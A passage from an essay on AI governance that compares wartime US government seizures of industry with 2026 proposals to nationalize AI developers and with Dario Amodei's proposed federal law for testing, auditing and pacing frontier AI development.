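The wartime seizures gave presidents much less power than this, partly because operators depended heavily on workers. Krug had to bargain with John L. Lewis because he could not mine coal without the miners, and the Army needed crews to run the trains throughout its railroad seizure. If AI systems took over much of the research at a seized developer, its operator would no longer face this check. Legal checks would then matter more, and in the past they worked unevenly. The Supreme Court ended the steel seizure within two months, but the Army kept the railroads for nearly two years. A president who controlled the only leading AI developer might be just as slow to return it.

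### Confiscation and its critics

Others want to take the companies away from their owners permanently. In the column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, national security journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalizing the AI companies. He describes them as a dangerous enterprise that is "embedding itself within the Security State" and wants the American left to be more ambitious about expropriating them. Some Republicans support federal ownership stakes in AI companies, and Techdirt accused them of hypocrisy in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

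Nationalization would go well beyond what Roosevelt and Truman did. The Constitution would require the government to pay just compensation for taking ownership, and Anthropic has had a market price since it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. That requirement would rule out Ackerman's proposal to send the owners off with "$20 and bus fare". Ackerman also worries about the security state, but the two remaining seizure laws exist mainly to supply the armed forces, so a president who used them would tie the company more closely to the military.

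*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a research organization that favors free markets, rejects all such plans. Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security or protecting jobs. The record of past seizures partly supports his skepticism. Government control did not make Brewster a good aircraft company, and federal possession of the mines did not stop the Centralia explosion. But the government gave nearly all the businesses back, and officials often wanted to leave sooner than the White House would let them, so the seizures do not show that temporary control turns into permanent ownership.

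A time limit was part of the reason, and current federal investments lack one. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts government stakes in 40 companies and calls them bids for control without an exit strategy. Thierer's argument is therefore stronger against such stakes than against a seizure under a law that set a date for returning the company.

### Power to block without power to run

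On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would leave AI developers in private hands. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators with employee-level access, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and rules for pacing development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that the government could block a model that failed independent safety tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

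Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they caused carelessly. He runs one of the companies the law would cover, and a rule that binds all of them would keep Anthropic from losing ground when it slows down. His interest is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but it does not make the proposal wrong.

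Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, thought they did not go far enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of them but doubted that audits would have real force, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without taking the exercise seriously. He also wrote that evaluators inside the companies already had less access than employees because the companies had secrets to protect.

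When the government ran the coal mines, Krug had the power to close dangerous ones but used it only after the Centralia explosion. Under Amodei's plan the government would not be responsible for producing new models, so it would have less reason than Krug to overlook a danger. It would still need testers who could keep up with the companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology identified a lack of them as a weakness at Commerce.

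The War Labor Board could not fine companies or get court orders against them, so Roosevelt had to seize plants to uphold its orders. Congress could give an AI regulator both powers, which would probably be enough for a company that wanted to stay in business. If a developer kept training a model that the regulator had blocked, officials might still want to take control of its computers and weights. The two surviving seizure laws would not clearly let them, because those laws cover companies that refuse to supply, and the developer would be refusing to stop. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised close oversight of AI companies, but Lau and colleagues found that it was still unclear what any AI law would look like.
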